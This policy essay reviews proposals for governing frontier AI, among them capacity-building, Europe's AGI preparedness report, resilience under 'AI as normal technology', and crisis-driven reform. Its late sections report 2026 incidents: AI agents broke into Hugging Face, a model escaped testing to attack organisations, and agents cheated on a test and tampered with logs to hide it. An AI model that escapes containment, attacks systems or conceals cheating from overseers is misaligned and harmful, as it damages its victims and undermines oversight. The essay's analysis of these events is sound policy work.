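Creating a new safety agency also seems like a poor task to postpone, because people have to negotiate its powers and learn their jobs, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. Detailed technical rules for systems that nobody has built could more reasonably wait, since AI may be able to help draft them. This division fits Winter and Bullock's advice quite well. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also make it easier for officials to use AI. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public, and changing procurement rules takes time.

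The test is hard to apply because it depends on the order in which AI's abilities appear, which nobody knows. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary, while waiting too long may do great harm. That is a good argument for training officials or drafting an agreement, but a poor one for spending hundreds of billions on infrastructure.

### A preparedness report for Europe

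Negele, Juijn and colleagues worry about exactly this kind of expensive mistake. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, find Europe badly prepared but do not propose a list of policies. They want the President of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally finished within six months. It would study three questions:

- **How can Europe gain economically from AGI and stay sovereign?** This includes deciding which uses, perhaps military ones, need AI under full European control, and whether Europe should build frontier models at all.
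- **How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?** The report would ask what pay and freedom might persuade a leading AI scientist to work for a European government, what should allow officials to make decisions faster than usual, and how to avoid waste if AGI is slow to arrive.
- **How can Europe strengthen international stability and shared prosperity?** One possibility is to develop hardware that lets the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement.

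The report would set out who should do what and by when, and leave the decisions to governments and legislatures. Unlike a law, it would impose no duties on companies and give no agency new powers. Its lead author would have political standing and technical credibility, work independently of governments and industry, and report directly to the Commission President.

The proposal gives three reasons for studying first. Europe may have only a few chances to get large decisions right, and a huge investment in data centres could be wasted if the technology changes. AGI would also affect economic, social and defence policy, which different parts of the EU and its member states control. Finally, technical details can undermine a policy. For instance, rules based on training computation may miss progress that comes from using more computation when a model runs.

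Europe's experience with AI legislation supports some of this caution. The AI Act took over three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations warns in *The closing window for AI governance* that the law may have been premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach. The think tank, which published the preparedness proposal jointly with RAND Europe, wants more technical expertise in government, better forecasting and policy processes that can adapt faster.

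A report can become a substitute for action. The model for the proposed six-month study is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which made 383 recommendations. A year later the EU had fully implemented 43 of them, or 11.2%. Negele and colleagues answer that Draghi still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness, and made it easier for politicians to justify unpopular decisions. Those effects have some value, but governments would still need to train inspectors. The study makes more sense if governments recruit AI experts at the same time, since they will need them whatever it concludes.

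### Capacity without the power to stop anything

People who want immediate restrictions on frontier AI can object that a government could adopt all of these measures, discover that a model is extremely dangerous, and have no legal means of stopping its release. Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident in the benefits of restriction will think the approach "does not go far enough", but says they should still prefer it to the status quo.

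Winter and Bullock also reply on political grounds that a moratorium on data centres or a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so supporters of those policies should back capacity-building in the meantime. They share the worry that rival states would keep developing frontier AI anyway, and add that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

The American testing centre's troubles weaken the claim that building capacity is politically realistic. Almost everyone says they support government testing, including the leading companies and the Trump administration, yet the centre remains small and has no leader. Modest measures may be easier to pass than a treaty but still difficult.

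A more serious weakness is that *Radical Optionality* doesn't include a power to stop a release. Suppose government testers find that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The paper's measures would get this information to the right officials quickly and securely, and preparation would shorten the work of designing and enforcing a restriction. But if the developer insisted on releasing the model and no existing law applied, Congress would still have to pass that restriction, and it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

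Winter and Bullock deliberately left out the option of closing this gap by widening emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They fear that a government would abuse these powers. In their view, the US government was already misusing emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that in a real emergency, a government might need to force a company to change a dangerous model.

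They do mention conditional rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which take effect only if a stated event occurs. Such a rule could let an agency block a release after a particular test result, without a vote during the crisis. This seems to be the best answer to the complaint, but it is much closer to regulation than a reporting duty is, and companies would probably resist it more. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years has reason to insist on conditional rules now.

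### Whether light duties stay light

Sceptics of government have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this giving the government a hammer, and admit they cannot rule out abuse. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agency, and that most of their proposals would help the government gather information or improve its hiring, without letting officials give companies orders. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad to have a competent regulator.

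Supervision by politicians has its own dangers. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) described how officials at the testing centre, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to the White House. An elected government can use this contact to restrain an overzealous agency, but it can also press the agency to produce convenient results. If nobody trusts the centre's findings, the government has fewer options.

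Winter and Bullock illustrate the burden on companies with a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The official text in the Federal Register (2024) shows that the rule would have required more than that. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or acquiring a very large computing cluster, would have sent an email every quarter. The government would then have sent questions about the company's plans, security and safety test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

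The government estimated that the work would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought at most 15 companies qualified. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company, about two months of one person's time. If only five companies qualified, as Winter and Bullock suppose, each would need 1,000 hours.

Industry groups said the estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, called quarterly reporting too burdensome and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, also objected to the schedule. Lobby groups have an incentive to exaggerate, but official estimates are also unreliable. Rinehart cites a government audit that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another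 too high by more than 12 million hours. As a rough check, Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from about 280 to 1,140 hours per company.

Even the largest cost that Rinehart quotes, a technology executive's figure of $815,500 a year, is small for companies of this size. SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company at that threshold the cost would be less than 0.2% of revenue. So "one email" is misleading, but Winter and Bullock are roughly right that the rule would not have slowed the leading companies much. It might have been harder on others. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that open-source projects could suffer most, because it is often unclear who owns or controls them.

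The sceptics have better evidence that duties grow. The federal reporting rule began as a single survey in January 2024, and by September the government wanted reports every quarter. Winter and Bullock themselves describe outside audits as the next step after reporting and transparency, and accept that audits cost more. Duties also accumulate across jurisdictions. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California and the EU vary theirs with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under SB 53, companies must review their published safety framework every year and justify any "material modification" within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. Growth is not inevitable, though, since the federal reporting rule disappeared after a change of president.

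The number of companies a rule covers can matter more than the amount of work it requires from each. Rinehart also examined a California privacy rule that was officially estimated to take each business 120 hours in the first year. If it applied to all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, the total would be about 6.3 million hours, over a thousand times the total for the federal AI rule. This is a problem for Winter and Bullock, because an agency that can update a definition to keep up with technology could also expand it to cover thousands of smaller companies. A legislature could let the agency adjust the technical threshold but set a minimum company size in the statute, so that extending the duties to small companies would require another vote.

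## The case for acting on evidence and strengthening resilience

Winter and Bullock's measures would mostly help governments understand and supervise AI companies. Another group of researchers is more concerned with the hospitals, power grids and software that a misused or faulty AI system could damage. They want governments to respond to AI's observable effects and, in the meantime, to make society better at absorbing shocks, an ability they call resilience. They think this is worth doing no matter when transformative AI arrives.

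Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of this view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title confused people, so Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, and think people can likewise stay in control of AI.

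In their account, invention produces better AI methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through workplaces and institutions. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators before using it, and may then find that it doesn't work. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

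Even popular products take time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now over two years old. A more recent argument comes from Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, who estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for the result. Suppose a project takes 30 days, ten of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster:

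20 + (10 ÷ 10) = 21 days

Even if AI made coding instant, 20 days of other work would remain. People who expect a sudden transformation think AI will take over that work too, which would make the total much shorter.

If harms come mainly from the use of AI, and that use spreads slowly, governments can watch for problems and regulate as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

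They also distrust calculations like those of Scher and colleagues or Winter and Bullock. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is sensible, but it still involves judging probabilities. A government that spends $1 billion on resilience instead of $50 billion has made a judgement about the danger, even if it never states a number.

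### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) revised the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinions about AI by whether people take two possibilities seriously: that it could transform society, and that laws, organisations and habits will limit how fast it does so. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle take only the first seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules take only the second seriously. Kapoor and colleagues accept both, and think few other people do.

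Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also ask whether computer simulation could do some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it, which are questions that someone who wants to protect the existing system need not ask.

The 2025 essay already described electricity as both transformative and normal, so calling AI transformative was not new, although it may look like a concession. The main causal claim is still that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects.

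The biggest change is in how Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they gave it a few sentences, thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely, and held that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In November the new organisation listed how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its research agenda, although its founders still doubt that AI can do open-ended research.

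They also ask more of institutions. The 2025 essay criticized excessive procedure but relied on cautious institutions to keep AI out of dangerous uses until it was reliable. The 2026 essay still calls institutions a source of stability, but it also calls for "dramatic institutional change." These aims are in tension. If reform cuts the time a medical AI product takes to reach patients from ten years to two, patients benefit sooner, but everyone has eight fewer years to notice what might go wrong.

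Kapoor and Narayanan have softened their opposition to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) says that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and calls export controls on chips a modest intervention. They still think such limits gain a few months at most, because openly released models follow closely behind the best ones.

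### Measures that keep their value if forecasts are wrong

Computer security shows what resilience involves. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at issuing patches. Nobody restricted access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

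They admit the change was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think AI may upset the balance again. So they would pay experts to use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and report the flaws they find. Those systems would stay vulnerable until someone installed the patches, which can take far longer than finding the flaws.

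Defences against biological attack can also be separate from the AI model. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well against a customer who got the idea from a textbook, but it works badly if the customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

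The institutional measures Narayanan and Kapoor suggest are more varied: a duty to report AI accidents, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and support for the free press. Several would fit easily into *Radical Optionality*.

A resilience measure that addresses existing problems is useful even if AI never improves again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 billion programme to secure hospitals' computers prevents $300 million a year in losses from ordinary attacks. The programme would pay for itself in a little over three years with no further AI progress, or in 20 months if AI doubled the losses it prevents. By contrast, a treaty organisation to inspect data centres would be worth very little if dangerous AI never arrived.

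However, forecasts still matter for deciding how much to do and how quickly, because a measure can be worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives and yet be far too small if AI arrives early. Securing a tenth of hospitals each year is good policy if AI becomes a serious threat in 2040, but it will leave most hospitals unprotected if that happens in 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one group of policies they recommend is not safe under every forecast. These policies include promoting open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several competing regulators. They would prevent a few companies from controlling AI and keep a flaw in one model from exposing everyone who depends on it, but they could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments can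 reorganise regulators, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model once a company has released it. Collingridge favours decisions that are easy to reverse, so by his standard open release is a poor choice for anyone unsure about superintelligence.

### Permissionless innovation

This view differs from a general case against regulating AI, though readers can easily confuse the two. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer, author of *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), is a well-known advocate of the general case. He would let people try new technologies by default and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop them. If something goes wrong, he would rely mostly on existing remedies, such as negligence suits, contract law and consumer protection.

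Narayanan and Kapoor share Thierer's dislike of restrictions based on harms nobody has seen yet, but they expect new laws to be necessary. In their history of American industry, competition drove steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners to neglect safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They add that harm is easier to trace in some industries than in others. When a faulty car causes a crash, the link to the product is fairly clear and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is extremely hard to show that social media caused a harm, and the research is still contested. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others will resemble social media.

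They also think regulation can speed up the use of a technology. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

Suppose criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers. Thierer would prosecute the criminals and let the hospital sue a negligent software supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a public programme to find and fix such weaknesses beforehand, and a duty to report attacks so that other hospitals could learn from them. Someone who favours restriction would have kept the model off the market. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

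### How much evidence is enough

A policy of responding to evidence faces the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because models change quickly while evidence about their effects builds up slowly, so a careful study may describe a system that people have stopped using. In Collingridge's similar dilemma, the main problem with waiting is that the technology becomes entrenched. With AI, serious harm could also occur before there is evidence of the risk.

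In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a demand for strong evidence is not neutral between these two mistakes. It can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, most likely rare disasters and dangers that only the companies can study. They also point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" have been used before as a delaying tactic, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

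The historical comparison supports only part of the case. By 1965 there was already a great deal of evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry's tactic was to dispute it. For the most extreme AI risks, much of the evidence does not exist yet. The precedents are therefore a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but they don't show that the proof already exists.

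Casper and colleagues propose making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation. They set out 15 regulatory goals for identifying, studying and debating AI risks, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, could do substantially more towards them. Narayanan and Kapoor, their supposed opponents in the debate, largely agree on this point and also want "evidence-seeking policies". They complain that the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures, depends on what journalists happen to report, and that little is known about how criminals use AI.

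They disagree about what a government may do while the evidence is still incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that if sensible citizens can disagree about whether a danger is real, a liberal government may not restrict anyone's freedom on the strength of it. A duty to report passes that test fairly easily, but a ban on training larger models does not. However, if the first clear evidence of a danger would be the disaster itself, better reporting may never produce the proof this principle requires. A government would then have to either restrict AI on disputed grounds or accept the risk.

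### Harms that do not wait for adoption

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right even so, because it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences if AI is abnormal. Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond depends on who has to adopt AI before the harm can happen.

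| Harm | Who has to adopt AI first | Time that slow adoption gives |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across an industry | Most of its employers | Probably years, perhaps decades |
| AI failures in hospitals or power grids | The organisations that run them | Years if they are cautious, much less if they are not |
| Cyberattack | The attackers | Almost none |
| Biological attack | The attackers | Almost none, though the physical work takes time |
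| Loss of control inside an AI company | The company | Almost none |

The premise that slow adoption leaves time to prepare is most convincing for jobs. It looks weaker for infrastructure than it did in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor said they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks and named the adoption rate as a key measure to track. In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the operators of these systems are already using up their time to prepare.

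The premise of slow adoption fails for deliberate attacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A technology that accounts for 3% of working hours can still be available to every criminal who wants it. Slow adoption may even make matters worse, because hospitals that need AI to find their own weaknesses are among the slow adopters. The delays also hold back AI's benefits more than its harms, since a new medicine has to pass clinical trials but an attacker can release a pathogen without approval.

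Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society has prepared. Computer security gives some reason for optimism, since defenders eventually caught up with computer worms. It is a less reliable guide to biology, because protection against a pathogen can't be sent out overnight like a software patch. In biology, a short delay in releasing a model could be valuable if defenders use it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

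Loss of control inside an AI company is an even harder case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it any power. This fairly describes how a bank buys software, but an AI company is both the inventor and the first user. It can give a new model access to its own code and computers on the day training ends, before any customer or regulator has seen it. Narayanan observes that AI is already changing software engineering and AI research ahead of other professions.

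A system might also behave well in minor tasks only because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. They add that secure infrastructure would help contain a system that escaped. Such infrastructure does less to stop a company's leaders from using an obedient AI to seize power, and the 2025 essay does not cover military AI. People who think these are the main dangers will want inspectors or limits inside the companies, even if they agree with the rest of the resilience programme.

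### Why governments neglect resilience

Governments haven't adopted more of these measures, even though they seem useful under almost any forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, and the companies bear most of the cost. Protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities requires Congress to provide money, several agencies to work together, and local managers to act on what they learn. American government has become bad at this sort of work. Even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support, Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action.

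RAND gives governments a self-interested reason to manage AI's risks. If accidents and misuse become common, the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of the benefit is left after paying for the damage, so a country that manages the risks well gains an advantage over its rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that do not invest in resilience now may have to fall back later on emergency restrictions, which would probably be more burdensome and less effective.

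## Whether reform has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that an emergency may be the only time when rival governments will agree to restrict AI together. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which the British think tank Chatham House published in March, they say that binding global coordination on AI is close to impossible at present, but that a crisis could open a short window for it. They argue that the quality of the result would depend heavily on what governments had prepared. They don't want a crisis, and they describe their approach as "explicitly second-best".

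The deadlock starts with the two leading powers. The United States can regulate its own AI companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from a treaty that binds them. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its companies' training methods and model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology, and most international bodies cannot force anyone to comply. AI companies also far outspend governments. In 2023, Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

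The argument concerns binding agreements between states. Ordinary laws on AI, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, have passed without an AI disaster.

### What decides whether a crisis leads to reform

Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors: framing, legitimate authority, existing channels and aligned incentives. Suppose several large banks rely on the same AI system, it fails, and payments stop in a dozen countries.

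Framing is what kind of event people take a crisis to be. If they see it as one supplier's faulty product, regulators will fine the supplier and do nothing more. If they see it as something that could happen to any country, leaders can justify a joint response, including measures that would normally look excessive.

Somebody also has to decide quickly what to do. Crises tend to temporarily concentrate power in ministers, regulators or technical experts, who can then overcome opponents who could normally block them. This works only if others accept their right to decide. Most banks would probably obey a central bank, but they might ignore a new AI office.

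Carrying out a decision then requires channels such as legal powers, international forums and emergency procedures. Crises speed up the use of these channels but rarely create them. For the failed payments, the Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators across countries and already has arrangements for crises. No comparable body exists for an AI system that escapes from its developer.

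Incentives determine whether a reform lasts. Once payments resume, the banks will complain about the cost of the new rules and ministers will turn to other problems. The rules survive if enough governments and companies still gain from them, and if policy entrepreneurs hold the coalition together.

### Four crises and their results

Wilkinson and colleagues work through three crises and mention the Chernobyl nuclear accident more briefly.

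| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What governments adopted, and when | What lapsed or never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency and its voluntary guidelines | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986; Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | Penalties for unsafe reactors never came |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and a forum of financial regulators | US bank rescue, October 2008; Financial Stability Board, April 2009; Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010; Basel III rules on bank capital, from December 2010 | Congress loosened US rules for mid-sized banks in 2018 |
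| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | A new British cyber centre, a software patch and UN norms from 2015 | British reforms to the handling of cyber emergencies | No new binding international rules |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its binding health regulations | Separate national measures from early 2020; Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Firm commitments on sharing vaccines and on money never came |

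The response to the 2008 financial crisis is the clearest success. The crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values and hit every major economy at once, so no government could treat it as a rival's problem. Central banks already had emergency powers, and experts could explain how the trouble spread. Congress approved the American rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The blogger gabsherm points out in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the Treasury had drafted a proposal for the rescue months earlier.

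The permanent rules took years, and some of them weakened as memories faded. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed looser supervision. Poorer countries also had to live with rules they had hardly any part in writing.

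WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers' files and demanded payment, was a much smaller crisis. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

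WannaCry's international results look limited. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped to clarify that states should not target hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But UN experts had already drawn up norms against this in 2015. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack exploited the same flaw and, by most estimates, did more damage. The British and American governments attributed it to the Russian military.

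COVID-19 is a warning that even a severe crisis may not lead to strong reform. Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of the full toll run from 19 to 36 million, yet countries mostly responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues blame a weak WHO, disputes about where the virus came from, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement came five years later, and it omitted the most important commitments or left them non-binding.

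A crisis can prompt reform without fixing the institution. The WHO's members rewrote its health regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The reform failed when a worse crisis arrived, because the WHO could not make governments use the channels that existed. An AI institute with good experts and no powers could end up in the same position.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Five months later, countries adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. The first took effect that October and the second in February 1987. Negotiators could work this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

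The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their reactors, followed only in June 1994 and took effect in October 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the convention cannot be attributed to Chernobyl alone. Even this convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. If AI follows the same pattern, a crisis might quickly lead to a duty to report accidents, but limits on the technology itself might take a decade.

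### Disasters that changed little

Wilkinson and colleagues draw on the theory of focusing events, much of which was developed by the American political scientist Thomas Birkland. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, that affect a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Because the public and policymakers find out together, officials and companies have little chance to control the story. But an AI company may learn of an incident long before anyone else and can decide how much to disclose.

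Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar shocks had quite different effects on American politics. Scientists and engineers had long been pressing for better protection against earthquakes, and each new one drew attention to their proposals. No comparable group was pressing for protection against hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass an oil pollution law that it had been arguing about for over a decade.

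Many shocking events lead to no such law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. The administration reorganised the regulator, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety.

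A list of famous reforms leaves such cases out, and this can badly mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 disasters occur and major reform follows ten of them, while one further reform happens without a disaster:

share of reforms that followed a disaster = 10 ÷ 11 = 91%

share of disasters that led to reform = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Studying only past reforms suggests that change nearly always needs a disaster, but it hides how unreliably disasters lead to change. Wilkinson and colleagues partly guard against this bias by including COVID-19 and noting that the climate crisis has so far produced inadequate commitments. Still, they draw four factors from three detailed cases, so the factors could be made to fit almost any outcome.

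One of their own examples also suggests that reform doesn't always need a crisis. American officials had fully drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before other governments were ready for it. The amendment phases down a group of refrigerant gases. In 2016, once there was enough political support, countries adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, without a new disaster to prompt them. Airline deregulation passed in much the same way. An election or a change in political mood can also create an opportunity to pass a reform that has already been drafted.

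### The problem stream in late 2026

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote before the events of summer 2026, so those events offer a small test of the argument. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

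Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, told senators on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. He said that some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, called such incidents "our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

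In Kingdon's terms, politicians quickly came to see a condition as a problem for government. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, began investigating OpenAI (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and members of both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

They have not agreed on what the problem is, and each description of it leads to a different law. Hawley thinks the problem is that companies do not pay for the damage their systems cause, which calls for a liability law. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, thinks companies have lost control of their products. He wants licences for AI systems and a halt to recursive self-improvement (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence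 race*). Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told the senators that some water and power utilities do not have enough staff to watch their own networks.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports more worrying evidence from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want training to stop. OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back. Even if these fears are well founded, they make a weak focusing event because they are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can examine the models. Senator Andy Kim complained at the hearing that policymakers don't know how many incidents companies have failed to report.

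### Which proposals are ready

Congress can work from several existing bills, including the bill to give the government's AI testing centre a basis in law, Grassley's bill to protect whistleblowers, and a 2025 bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin that would apply product liability to AI. All of them expire when the present Congress ends in January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked senators to consider going further and making companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

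Much less is ready at the international level. Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft treaty, but only researchers back it, unlike the Kigali amendment, which had government support. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments should settle the main obligations of an "off-the-shelf" agreement, and how to carry them out, before a crisis. They also think it should use existing enforcement bodies and come in separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that suit the crisis.

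The European Union had the AI Act in place before the incidents. Its AI Office gained powers to investigate and fine AI developers on 2 August, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. The office sent both companies requests for information in October, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. This fits the claim that crises work through existing channels, but it may also show the limits of a law written before the crisis. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so lawyers dispute whether it applies (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

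### The politics stream

At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 world leaders expressed concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That week 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

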